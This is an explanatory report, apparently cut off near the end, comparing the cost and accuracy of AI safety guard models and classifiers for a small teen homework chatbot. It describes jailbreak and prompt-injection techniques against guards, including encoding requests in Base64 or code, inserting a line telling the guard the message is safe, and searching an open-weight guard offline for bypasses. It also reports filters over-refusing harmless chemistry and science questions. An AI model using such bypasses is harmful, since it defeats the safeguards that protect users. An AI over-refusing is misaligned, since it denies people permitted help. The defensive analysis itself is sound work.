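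Several departing employees blame their companies' priorities. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned. In a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he says that the companies building AI aren't nearly careful enough and that the problem goes deeper than particular rules. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* reports a similar complaint from Mrinank Sharma, who described constant pressure to set aside what matters most. People who resign in protest are not a neutral sample, but Robinson and Sharma both knew how their employers made safety decisions.

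Amodei has answered such criticism with a list of sacrifices Anthropic has made, including delaying its Mythos model and aggressively filtering biological requests. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* presents this list alongside a critic's, which includes the company's decision to drop its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Both lists describe decisions in which Anthropic had enough money to have a choice.

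Scarce expertise is harder to separate from cost, because a rich laboratory can outbid everyone else for the same people. The 28 researchers who competed with Anthropic's agents came from a pool already screened by a recruiting company, and a full eight-hour proposal cost $1,200. Agents may make this expertise less scarce. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running experiments to designing good tests. If so, small developers will need fewer people who can invent training methods but will still need someone who can tell whether the result is safe.

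Retraining costs explain why only a few organisations can change how a frontier model is trained. They explain much less about the safety of an 8B chatbot, where the compute for a fix costs less than the tests. Comparable figures for safety staff and spending would allow a better test of the claim by showing whether safety work rises with a developer's resources or varies widely among equally rich developers, but laboratories rarely publish them. According to Mathur, Amodei has proposed a law that would place independent evaluators inside frontier companies with access like an employee's. That would let outsiders find failures they can't see now, even if retraining costs stayed the same.

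## Rules supplied at run time: OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard

A guard model lets the homework company change its rules without retraining the chatbot. But the guard is also a trained model, so a new rule may require retraining it.

People build a conventional guard, or safety classifier, by labeling thousands of messages safe or unsafe under a written policy and training a model to predict the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the classifier never sees the policy. It has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common. If most of the romantic role-play in the training data contains the word "darling", the classifier may learn to look for that word.

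Such classifiers run quickly and cheaply and can be very accurate, but a policy change can make their training data out of date. Suppose the company forbids all romantic role-play with teenagers and later decides to allow rehearsals for a school play. Some of the old labels are now wrong, so somebody has to find and correct them, add examples of rehearsals and retrain the classifier.

Pasting the new policy into a conventional guard's prompt is unlikely to help. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tried this with Meta's Llama Guard on posts from the social network Bluesky. They measured F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that break the rules) with recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that the model flags) and is low if either is low. Llama Guard scored 0.14, while the general model it was built from scored 0.44.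 Giving Llama Guard the full policy didn't close the gap.

### A guard that reads the policy

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight guard models with 20 and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI fine-tuned them from gpt-oss, its open-weight reasoning models. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, modify and deploy them for free. The developer supplies a written policy along with the content to check, and can change the rules by editing the policy. The model reasons about how the policy applies to the content before it gives a verdict.

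OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy with instructions, definitions, criteria and borderline examples. The model can handle about 10,000 tokens of policy, but early testing suggests that 400 to 600 tokens works best. That length suits a ten-person company better than Meta, whose moderation policy Majumdar and colleagues counted at 26,298 words.

A shortened policy for the homework company might look like this:

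- *Instructions:* Return 1 if the message breaks this policy and 0 if it doesn't, and name the rule that applies.
- *Definition:* Romantic role-play means that the chatbot speaks as the user's partner or admirer.
- *Violates:* A user who seems to be under 18 asks for romantic role-play.
- *Safe:* A user asks about romance in a book, play or film.
- *Examples:* "Why does Juliet trust Romeo?" is 0. "I'm 14, pretend you're my boyfriend" is 1.

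A student writes, "I'm in year 9 and we're doing Romeo and Juliet. You be Romeo and tell me you love me." The company's software sends the policy as the system message and the student's words as the user message, and sets the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. The model writes its reasoning in one channel and its verdict in another.

Sound reasoning would go roughly as follows. A year 9 student is 13 or 14, so the user seems to be under 18. She wants the chatbot to speak as her admirer, which fits the definition of romantic role-play. Her mention of a play suggests that the message is safe, but she isn't asking about the play, so the verdict is 1. The software can then offer to discuss the scene instead. If a user talks about self-harm, the software could reply with a fixed answer that a qualified person wrote in advance, so the chatbot would never have to learn it.

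When a drama teacher complains, the company adds a line that allows students to rehearse a published play for school. The edit takes a few minutes, but it makes this message harder to judge, because "tell me you love me" may or may not be a request for Shakespeare's lines. The guide advises developers to state which rule applies when two conflict and to send ambiguous cases to a person. The company might specify that the exception covers only the words of the play.

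### How accurate it is

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the results in the table. In the first test, the model receives several policies at once and must judge the content correctly under every one. The other two tests, scored by F1, use public datasets: a moderation dataset that OpenAI published in 2022 and ToxicChat, which contains user messages to an open-source chatbot. Safety Reasoner is OpenAI's internal guard, and gpt-5-thinking was one of its large general models.

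| Model | All policies correct | 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

A score of 46% can reflect much higher accuracy on each policy. If each item came with five policies, for instance, a model that judged each one correctly 86% of the time would get all five right on only about 47% of items. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so a developer can't tell from the score how often the guard will be right about a single policy.

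The smaller guard does almost as well as the larger one, which helps small companies. The 20B model fits on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, according to its model card, as quoted by TechInformed. It also roughly matches gpt-5-thinking, but OpenAI wrote the policies for the first two tests, and its guards may have learned to read policies written in OpenAI's style.

### What OpenAI does with its own version

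OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks. It also says that reasoning takes time and compute, which makes the model hard to run on all content. A conventional classifier processes a message once to produce a score, while a reasoning guard also has to generate its reasoning one token at a time.

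Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to match human experts' judgements under a given policy, has the same weakness. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out messages that might be relevant, and Safety Reasoner checks only those. Sometimes it runs in the background, so the user doesn't have to wait but OpenAI can still step in.

In some launches, safety reasoning reached 16% of total compute, or about 19 cents for every dollar of compute spent on everything else. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and a lot of reasoning, then adjusts the policies as it learns what the risks are. It can do this because changing Safety Reasoner's policy takes less time than retraining a classifier. A company that can't afford that much compute has to be more selective about what it checks.

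### When reading the rules is cheaper than learning them

Let F be the cost of retraining a conventional classifier once, k the number of rule changes a year, n the number of requests a year and g the extra cost of reasoning about one request. The reasoning guard is cheaper when

g × n < k × F

If retraining takes 10,000 new labels at $2 each (a little over two minutes of work at $50 an hour), F is $20,000. If the rules change four times a year, retraining costs $80,000 a year. The homework company handles 36.5 million requests a year, so the reasoning guard has to cost less than 0.22 cents per request to be cheaper than retraining.

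It probably costs more than that. *BabelSafe* (2026) timed gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at 13.3 seconds per item on one A100, about 250 times as long as a Llama Guard with 1 billion parameters. At $2.95 an hour, each item costs 1.1 cents. Majumdar and colleagues paid $17 to $63 to check 4,000 posts with hosted frontier models from OpenAI and Google, depending on the model and the length of the policy. The last column below assumes that a cheap filter sends only 5% of requests to the guard.

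| Guard | Cost per check | Break-even requests a year | Company's bill, every request | Company's bill, 5% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted frontier model, lowest bill | 0.43 cents | 18.8 million | $155,000 | $7,800 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on an A100 | 1.09 cents | 7.4 million | $397,000 | $19,800 |
| Hosted frontier model, highest bill | 1.58 cents | 5.1 million | $575,000 | $28,700 |

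These estimates are probably too high for gpt-oss-safeguard. The frontier models are larger and had to read images, and *BabelSafe* used a basic software library, whereas a production server can process many messages at once. But the cost on the A100 would have to fall by about 80% for the company to check every request for less than $80,000.

With a filter in front, the reasoning guard is clearly the better option. Checking 5,000 messages a day would take about 18 hours on one A100. A small filter could run on a card that costs 53 cents an hour, or $4,643 a year. The filter may need labelled examples, but it only has to recognise that a message is about romance or self-harm. Those topics stay the same when the company changes what it allows, so the filter should seldom need retraining. However, messages the filter misses never reach the guard. If the filter catches 95% of the messages that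 matter and the guard judges 90% of those correctly, the two together catch 85.5%.

The formula leaves out time, which may matter more to a company with a compliance deadline. Labeling 10,000 examples at that speed takes 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work for one person, while a company can rewrite and test a policy in a few days.

The $20,000 figure is also based on human labelling. The company could instead have a reasoning guard label 10,000 messages once, for $158 at the highest price in the table, then train a conventional classifier on those labels. At substantial volumes, this is much cheaper than running the guard on every message. But the classifier would learn the guard's mistakes, so somebody would have to check the labels, and each rule change would still require another training run.

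A guard can also apply a policy without reasoning at length. CoPE, a free model with 9 billion parameters, answers with a single token in under 200 milliseconds on an A100. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe training it on the same messages under contradictory policies. A message might violate one policy and be acceptable under another, so the model had to use the policy to get both right. To label the data, they ran an automated system with two wordings of each policy and manually reviewed only the messages where the results differed.

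Checking all of the homework company's requests at 200 milliseconds each would take one A100 less than six hours a day and cost about $6,000 a year. On the team's own tests, CoPE matched GPT-4o on self-harm, with an F1 of 88%, but scored only 73% on harassment. These figures warrant some caution because Chakrabarti and Willner work for Zentropi, which makes the model, and tested it only in English. CoPE doesn't explain its decisions, so an engineer who disagrees with one has to guess which part of the policy caused it.

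### Tests by other groups

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), from a group at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, is the hardest independent test. The group wrote 1,000 conversations with three policies for each. The first policy contains rules that can be judged separately. The second adds exceptions and conditions, so that one rule can cancel or tighten another. The third has similar rules built on invented concepts that can't have been in the model's training data. The table shows how often a model found every broken rule without wrongly naming any other.

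| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, whole policy | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, one rule at a time | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |

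The homework company needs a yes or no on a few rules, which is much easier than picking out six broken rules from about thirty. But its rehearsal line is the kind of exception that caused the drop from 38.6% to 2.0%. Checking one rule at a time, together with the parts of the policy that bear on it, restores most of the accuracy but costs more. An average policy of the middle kind has 29 rules, so the guard would run 29 times per conversation and g could rise many times over. A company with three rules would pay up to three times as much.

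Safety training may add little in easier cases. *AdaGuard* (2026), which presents a competing 4B guard, reports an average F1 of 90.5 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and 90.3 for both its own guard and Gemma 4 26B, a general Google model with no special training as a guard. A company that already runs a capable open-weight model could try giving it the policy before installing anything else.

Majumdar and colleagues tested supplying rules at run time, though not with gpt-oss-safeguard. With Bluesky's full policy, the best general model reached an F1 of 0.60 on 1,000 random posts, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. Detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%. Giving the model past decisions instead of rules worked about as well, with an F1 of 0.59, but cost about three times as much with frontier models. Only 27 of the 1,000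 posts were harmful, so small differences between these scores mean little.

Researchers have kept building alternatives. A second, unrelated paper called *AdaGuard* (2026) trained guards with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to judge agents' behaviour under rules the user supplies. Its 4B model was right 89.3% of the time on one benchmark and 71.8% on another. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no written policy at run time. Its system stores labelled past cases, finds those most like a new post and classifies the post by a vote among their labels. To change a rule, the operator relabels the relevant cases, which takes some work but no training. University groups have also made reasoning guards faster.

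### Ready-made policies and ROOST

Writing a good policy takes expertise that a ten-person company may not have. In March 2026 OpenAI published a set of teen-safety policies as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard and other reasoning models. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) lists the six areas they cover: graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities, age-restricted goods, and romantic or violent role-play. Common Sense Media, which rates media for families, and the organisation everyone.ai advised OpenAI on the policies.

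The policies spell out many small decisions in advance. The policy on dangerous activities allows a teenager to ask where to buy Benadryl, an allergy medicine, but not where to buy it for the "Benadryl challenge", which involves taking too much of it. It also prohibits messages that give "safety-first steps" for piercing an ear at home, which a classifier might allow if it had learned to associate safety language with acceptable content.

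This covers about half of the homework company's new rule. The company gets a policy on romantic role-play that specialists helped to shape, but none of the six areas is self-harm. The policy on dangerous activities refers self-harm cases to a separate policy, which the company would have to write. OpenAI calls the set a starting point and says it doesn't reflect all of OpenAI's internal safeguards.

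OpenAI released the policies through the non-profit ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools). Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox launched ROOST to make safety tools free, according to BOOM's *Google, OpenAI, and Allies Team Up to Tackle CSAM Using AI Technology*. ROOST tested gpt-oss-safeguard, helped write its user guide and runs a community where developers share policies and test results. Its free rules engine, Osprey, can handle clear cases with simple conditions and call the guard only for ambiguous ones, so a small team doesn't have to build that system itself.

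ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes the guard as a shared resource that nobody can withdraw. This matters to a small company because a hosted service can change its price or close. OpenAI keeps more control over the classifier for images of child sexual abuse that it announced in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026), the classifier is free but runs on OpenAI's servers, and only selected organisations such as ROOST can use it at first.

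There is little evidence that small teams rely on gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI names SafetyKit, ROOST, Tomoro and Discord as early testers, and ROOST planned a hackathon for December 2025. Neither OpenAI's nor ROOST's launch announcement names a company that uses the model on live traffic. OpenAI's use of Safety Reasoner shows that the method works in production, but OpenAI also has lightweight filters, human experts and a great deal of compute to support it.

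### False security

A free guard might make a company feel safer than it is, a concern Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI's new safety tools*. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the Montreal research institute Mila, told her that open weights help attackers as well as defenders. An attacker can download the guard, privately test hundreds of thousands of messages on it until one gets through, and then use that message against every company that runs the same guard.

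Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative replied that determined attackers will succeed anyway. His group had found by accident a method that bypassed the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. He thinks an open guard is still useful against less determined people. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expects some short-term harm but stronger defences in the long run, and he considers the tool useful for small enterprises that couldn't train their own.

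For the homework company, Trager's answer is mostly convincing. Its users are teenagers who try to get around the rules, and few of them will run an automated search against a 20B model. But they share tricks, and because the guard reads whatever they write, a student could add a line telling it that the message is safe. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make the model say "access granted" against its instructions. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the model it was built from. OpenAI ran that test in a chat setting, not with the guard classifying content, so the homework company should test such messages with its own policy before launch.

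OpenAI warns that the guard's reasoning may contain invented content, including rules that don't match the policy supplied. A clear explanation therefore doesn't prove that the guard applied the company's rule, so a reviewer still has to compare the verdict with the message.

Ordinary errors are a bigger risk than attacks, because rule-breaking messages are rare. On a random sample of Bluesky posts, the best model missed a third of the harmful ones, and 45% of the posts it flagged were harmless. If the homework company's guard did equally badly, it would miss a third of harmful conversations and interrupt almost as many harmless ones as harmful ones. The company can only measure its guard's error rates by labelling a sample of its own traffic, including messages the guard passed.

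John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist whom Nolan also quotes, objected that if the whole industry adopts OpenAI's standards, one organisation's view of safety could become everyone's. A guard that accepts any policy should reduce that danger, but ready-made policies partly bring it back, because companies with nobody qualified to write a policy are the most likely to use them unchanged.

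## A filter that became cheap at scale: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

A guard that reasons about a written policy is easy to change but slow. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are faster but harder to change, because they learn the rules in training and then give a score without writing out any reasoning. They are meant to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version, from February 2025, added 23.7% to the cost of running the model it protected. The second, from January 2026, adds about 1%.

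### Turning written rules into training data

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as how to acquire restricted chemicals. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote requests in each category and answers to them. The team then made more examples by translating these, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. Each example came from a known category, so nobody had to label it by hand.

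The team trained two classifiers on this data. The input classifier reads the user's message. The output classifier scores the answer token by token as Claude writes it, and the software cuts the answer off if the score passes a threshold. Adding training examples from the permitted categories improved the detection of attacks by more than 40%.

The prototype was too strict to use, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version covered only chemical weapons and used classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the one they guarded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 19, or 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post on the same work, says this increase was not statistically significant.

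The filter was more disruptive for people asking about chemistry. It blocked another 3.4% of harmless chemistry conversations and wrongly flagged 26% of the graduate-level chemistry questions in GPQA.

### Two stages instead of one

Further testing exposed attacks in which the question and the answer each looked harmless alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. Testers then found serious failures about half as often. But the new classifier cost 50% more to run, because reading the answers now took a model the size of Haiku rather than a smaller one.

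To bring the cost down, the team put a smaller classifier in front to pick out suspicious exchanges, much as OpenAI does for Safety Reasoner. The smaller classifier can raise many false alarms, since a false alarm leads to a second look and not to a refusal. If the small classifier costs c₁ per exchange, the large one costs c₂, and the small one passes on a share f, then

average cost = c₁ + f × c₂

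The small classifier was about a third of the size of the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. The average cost was therefore 33% + 10%, or 43% of the cost of running the large classifier on all traffic. The team also moved to newer models and improved the software that runs them, which cut the cost of the large classifier to a third of the old exchange classifier's. Overall, the system became 5.4 times cheaper, and the newer models and software contributed more to this than the two-stage design did.

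### Reusing the model's own activations

The small classifier now accounted for 77% of the cost, so the team replaced it with a probe, a very small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's layers contain. Google has since developed them as safeguards too.

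As Claude processes each token, its layers produce a long list of numbers, h. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

probability of harm = σ(w · h + b)

Claude has to compute its internal activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, or about 21,000 times as many.

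Training the probe was harder than running it. It has to score an answer while Claude is still writing, but each training label applies to a whole exchange, and a harmful answer may begin with a harmless paragraph. Ordinary training would teach the probe to be suspicious of that paragraph. The team averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word couldn't trigger a flag, and then weighted each position in the training loss by

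exp(z/τ) ÷ (sum of exp(z/τ) over all positions)

where z is the averaged score before σ is applied and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. A harmless opening has a low z and hardly counts. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange has a high z, so the probe pays heavily for it.

On a collection of past attacks, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless science questions. The two made different mistakes, and averaging their scores stopped more attacks than either did alone. The final system screens all traffic with the probe, passes about 5.5% of it to the Haiku classifier, and combines both scores.

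### Forty times cheaper, or twenty-nine

The table compares the four designs. A serious failure is an attack that got detailed answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Compute, relative to first generation | Serious failures per 1,000 test attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
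| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues describe the final system as 40 times cheaper (150 ÷ 3.5 is 43) than the exchange classifier, an intermediate design that cost more than the first generation. The final system is about 29 times cheaper than the first generation. Dividing the original 23.7% by 29 gives 0.8%, which fits the "roughly 1%" in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The match is somewhat coincidental because the 23.7% is a share of the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the 1% is for Claude Opus 4, which costs more to run, so any filter is a smaller share of its cost.

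Refusals fell by about a third on a like-for-like comparison. Cunningham's team found that a first-generation system refused 0.073% of live traffic, compared with 0.05% for the final system. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, but that is measured from a rate of 0.38%. Both intermediate designs refused less often than the final one.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious failure, and no single method got detailed answers to all eight questions. This evidence supports the claim that the cheap system holds up about as well as the expensive ones, but one failure is too few to show that it is the most robust. If it were only as robust as the two-classifier version, testers would still have had about a 48% chance of finding no more than one failure. Experts outside the bounty programme did find methods that worked on every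 question against that earlier version, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### A guard's size and the model's size

Part of the reason Anthropic can filter for 1% is that Claude itself is expensive to run. A chatbot and a guard both take about 2 operations per parameter for each token, so

relative compute = (guard's parameters × tokens it reads) ÷ (model's parameters × tokens it handles)

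If the guard processes all of the model's input and output, the ratio depends only on the sizes of the two. The last column below assumes a probe passes 5.5% of exchanges to the guard, as Anthropic's does, and leaves out the probe's compute, which is tiny.

| Model served | 8B guard on everything | 8B guard behind a probe |
|---|---|---|
| 400 billion parameters | 2% | 0.1% |
| 70 billion parameters | 11% | 0.6% |
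| 8 billion parameters | 100% | 5.5% |

If the 400-billion-parameter model used only 40 billion parameters for each token, the guard would add 20%.

The cost in money is lower than these percentages suggest, because a guard mostly processes input. A GPU can process a whole prompt in parallel, but to generate text, a model has to go through its weights again for each token. Anthropic charges five times as much for Claude's output tokens as for its input tokens. Suppose a homework request has 800 input tokens and 200 output tokens. If each input token costs 1 unit, the chatbot costs 800 + 5 × 200 = 1,800 units. An equally large guard that takes all 1,000 tokens as input costs 1,000 units, so it adds 56% to the cost rather than 100%.

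The published 23.7% is also an increase in monetary cost. Sharma and colleagues calculated it from Anthropic's prices and the average Claude.ai request, which had 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. A guard priced like Sonnet would have added 89%, but Haiku cost a little over a quarter as much, so the increase was about 24%.

An overhead of 100% would not by itself stop the homework company from using a filter like Anthropic's, because its bill is small. If the company already rents an H100 around the clock for its chatbot, an 8B guard may add nothing to the rent, because the two models' weights take up 32 GB of the card's 80 GB and the processor is idle for much of the day. The company would have to check that the card can keep up in the hours after school.

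### What the running cost leaves out

The 1% excludes everything Anthropic did before it switched the filter on. A small company could do some of that work. An earlier study of probes by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used about 70,000 synthetic prompts for training. At 500 tokens each and $10 per million tokens, they would cost $350 to generate. The homework company could have an open-weight model write similar examples from the company's own rules, though somebody would still have to write the rules and check a sample. The company would have to repeat the work whenever the rules changed, as it would with any conventional classifier.

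Anthropic also needed ordinary conversations to set the thresholds. It used WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations that anyone can download, and then measured refusals on a month of its own traffic. WildChat is a poor substitute for conversations with teenagers doing homework, but the homework-help company also has its own traffic. Measuring a refusal rate of 0.05% with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points takes 50,000 requests, which the company receives in half a day. A start-up with 1,000 requests a day would need seven weeks to receive that many.

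Most small developers can't afford paid testing. The first bounty programme paid out $95,000, and a public demonstration paid another $55,000 in prizes after four participants got through all its levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Even at $50 an hour, the 1,736 hours spent testing the final system would cost $86,800. The testers also found faults outside the classifiers, including a software bug that let some text through after the output classifier had flagged it. A small company's filter could easily have a similar bug, and without paid testers, nobody would be looking for it.

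The probe needs access to the model's activations, which a company has if it runs an open-weight model but not if it rents a closed one through an API. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) trained probes on open-weight Llama and Gemma models to detect malicious requests, without altering the models. The probes were more accurate when the user's message was followed by a 29-token instruction to classify it. Training a probe would be cheap for the homework company. Running 70,000 examples of 1,000 tokens through its 8B model takes 47 minutes on an H100 and costs $2.29. However, a probe works only with the model it was trained on, so the company would need a new one after every fine-tune or change of base model. An 8B model's activations may also contain less useful information than Claude's.

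It is unclear how well a probe would resist attacks on its own, because the 1,736 hours of testing covered the probe and the classifier together. Anthropic argues that internal activations are harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's answers. Cunningham and Peng's study raised the opposite possibility, that a probe could be weaker under direct attack because it is part of the model being attacked.

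A simpler method reuses the model's work without needing its activations. Since June 2026, Anthropic has had Claude write a short, hidden assessment of many conversations just after it answers. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, this catches 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It marks conversations for review but doesn't block them. Any company could add such a prompt, but for the homework company a 1% rate could mean 1,000 false flags a day, which would take 33 hours to read at two minutes each.

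### Weapons are rare in ordinary traffic

Very few people ask Claude about nerve agents, so it is easier for a filter on that topic to catch most attacks while refusing almost nobody. Broader filters affect more harmless questions. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with stricter safeguards in June 2026, a writer for Understanding AI reported in *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* that he asked it "What is protein?" and was moved to a less capable model. The question worked normally within days.

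The homework company would find its rule harder to apply because most of its users are under 18, and many write about love in novels or about being unhappy at school. A probe trained on this rule would probably send far more than 5.5% of exchanges to the 8B guard. If it sent 30%, the guard would add 30% to the chatbot's compute. The company could still afford that, but it would find a refusal rate of 0.05% very hard to match.

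## Guard models built on university budgets

Anthropic built its filter with paid testers, its own models and a month of live traffic. University groups have few of these resources, yet they publish new guard models every few months. Many groups adapt Llama Guard or compare their work with it. Meta made this free guard model by fine-tuning one of its Llama models to take a list of forbidden categories and a conversation as input and output "safe" or "unsafe". The first version, from 2023, has 7 billion parameters, and the third comes in sizes of 1 billion and 8 billion.

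### Translating a guard's training data

Llama Guard was trained mainly on English, and its developers warned that it might be unreliable in other languages. To test this, Shan and Yang (2025), in *SEALGuard*, collected 29,604 English prompts, of which 18,846 were harmless, 8,959 were harmful, and 1,799 were harmful prompts disguised with nine known jailbreak methods. The group, based at two universities in Melbourne, translated every prompt with Google Translate into nine languages spoken in Southeast Asia, including Indonesian, Thai, Khmer and Lao. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that existing guards caught.

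| Guard | English | Nine other languages | Jailbreaks, all ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59% | 50% | 41% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 60% | 29% | 22% |

The smaller Llama Guard's scores were steady across languages only because it did no better than flagging prompts at random. About 36% of the prompts it flagged were harmful, and so were 36% of all the test prompts.

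Shan and Yang built their own guard from SeaLLMs-v3-7B-Chat, an open-weight model that already handled these languages. They trained it on 5% of the data, or 1,480 prompts, each in ten languages, and kept all the translations of a prompt together so that no test prompt appeared in training in another language. They used LoRA on two RTX 3090 graphics cards to train the model to produce the right verdict after each prompt.

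Other groups had already labelled the prompts, so the data cost little. At 100 characters per prompt and an assumed $20 per million characters, translating the training set would cost $27. If each example has 300 tokens, one pass of training takes about five minutes on an H100 and costs about 25 cents.

SEALGuard caught 97% of harmful prompts across all ten languages, while Llama Guard 3 8B caught 49%. 99% of the prompts SEALGuard flagged were in fact harmful. A version with 1.5 billion parameters did almost as well. Before tuning, the 7B model had caught only 15% of harmful prompts.

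Most of that 48-point lead over Llama Guard has little to do with language. Llama Guard scored only 9 points lower in other languages than in English, where it already missed 41% of the harmful prompts. SEALGuard also had the advantage of training on the same kind of data as the test. All the harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, while the harmful ones came from collections of dangerous requests. A model could score well by learning to tell the collections apart, so the result doesn't show whether SEALGuard would wrongly flag a harmless question on a sensitive subject, such as a student asking in Tagalog why Romeo killed himself.

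The method is still useful to the homework company. Translating its 1,000 training examples of 4,000 characters each into nine languages would cost about $720 in total, while writing new ones would cost $8,300 per language. A speaker of each language should check a sample, because teenagers use slang and mix languages in ways that text translated from English doesn't reflect.

### A small guard that learns from new attacks

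Llama Guard also does worse on unfamiliar attacks in English. Yang, Fu and colleagues (*AdaptiveGuard*, 2025) gave the 8B version 100 plainly worded harmful prompts, and it caught 72% of them. It caught 20% when they hid the same requests inside code, and 12% when they encoded them in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits.

A group that included engineers from Transurban, a toll-road operator with a customer-service chatbot, built a guard model from GPT-2, an old language model with 137 million parameters. Training took 1.5 hours on one RTX 3090, which costs about 80 cents at 53 cents an hour.

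AdaptiveGuard looks for prompts unlike any it has seen. It turns each prompt into a list of numbers f and measures how far f lies from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe one:

distance = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here μ is the class average, and Σ describes how the training prompts vary around their averages. A deviation counts for more in directions where the training prompts vary little. The guard flags a prompt as unfamiliar if it is farther from the nearer class average than 99% of the training prompts were from theirs. It then updates itself with LoRA, using that prompt as a new example.

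AdaptiveGuard reached its best detection rate within two updates for half of the ten attacks tested. Llama Guard typically needed four when given the same updates. AdaptiveGuard also checked a prompt in 0.01 seconds and used 1.3 GB of memory, compared with 1.1 seconds and 27.1 GB for the 8B Llama Guard.

However, every prompt in the update experiment was a real attack. Judging by its precision in a separate test, the detector wrongly flagged about 33 of 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. At that rate, the homework company would get 3,500 false flags a day, and a guard that learned to treat them all as attacks would block more and more homework. A person therefore has to label the flagged prompts before the guard learns from them. False flags could also be more frequent for this company, because Yang and colleagues trained the guard on prompts under 100 characters, and students paste in whole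 paragraphs.

### Reasoning without writing it down

A guard that reasons before it answers, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, spends most of its time generating text. GuardReasoner, an academic guard, generates about 289 tokens for each verdict. In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) trained a guard, CoLaGuard, to replace that text with six internal steps.

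Normally, a model chooses a token, converts it into a list of numbers and uses those numbers as its next input. CoLaGuard skips the choice of token and feeds its internal state h back in. Because a pretrained model expects tokens, the researchers mix in something more familiar:

next input = 0.6 × h + 0.4 × e

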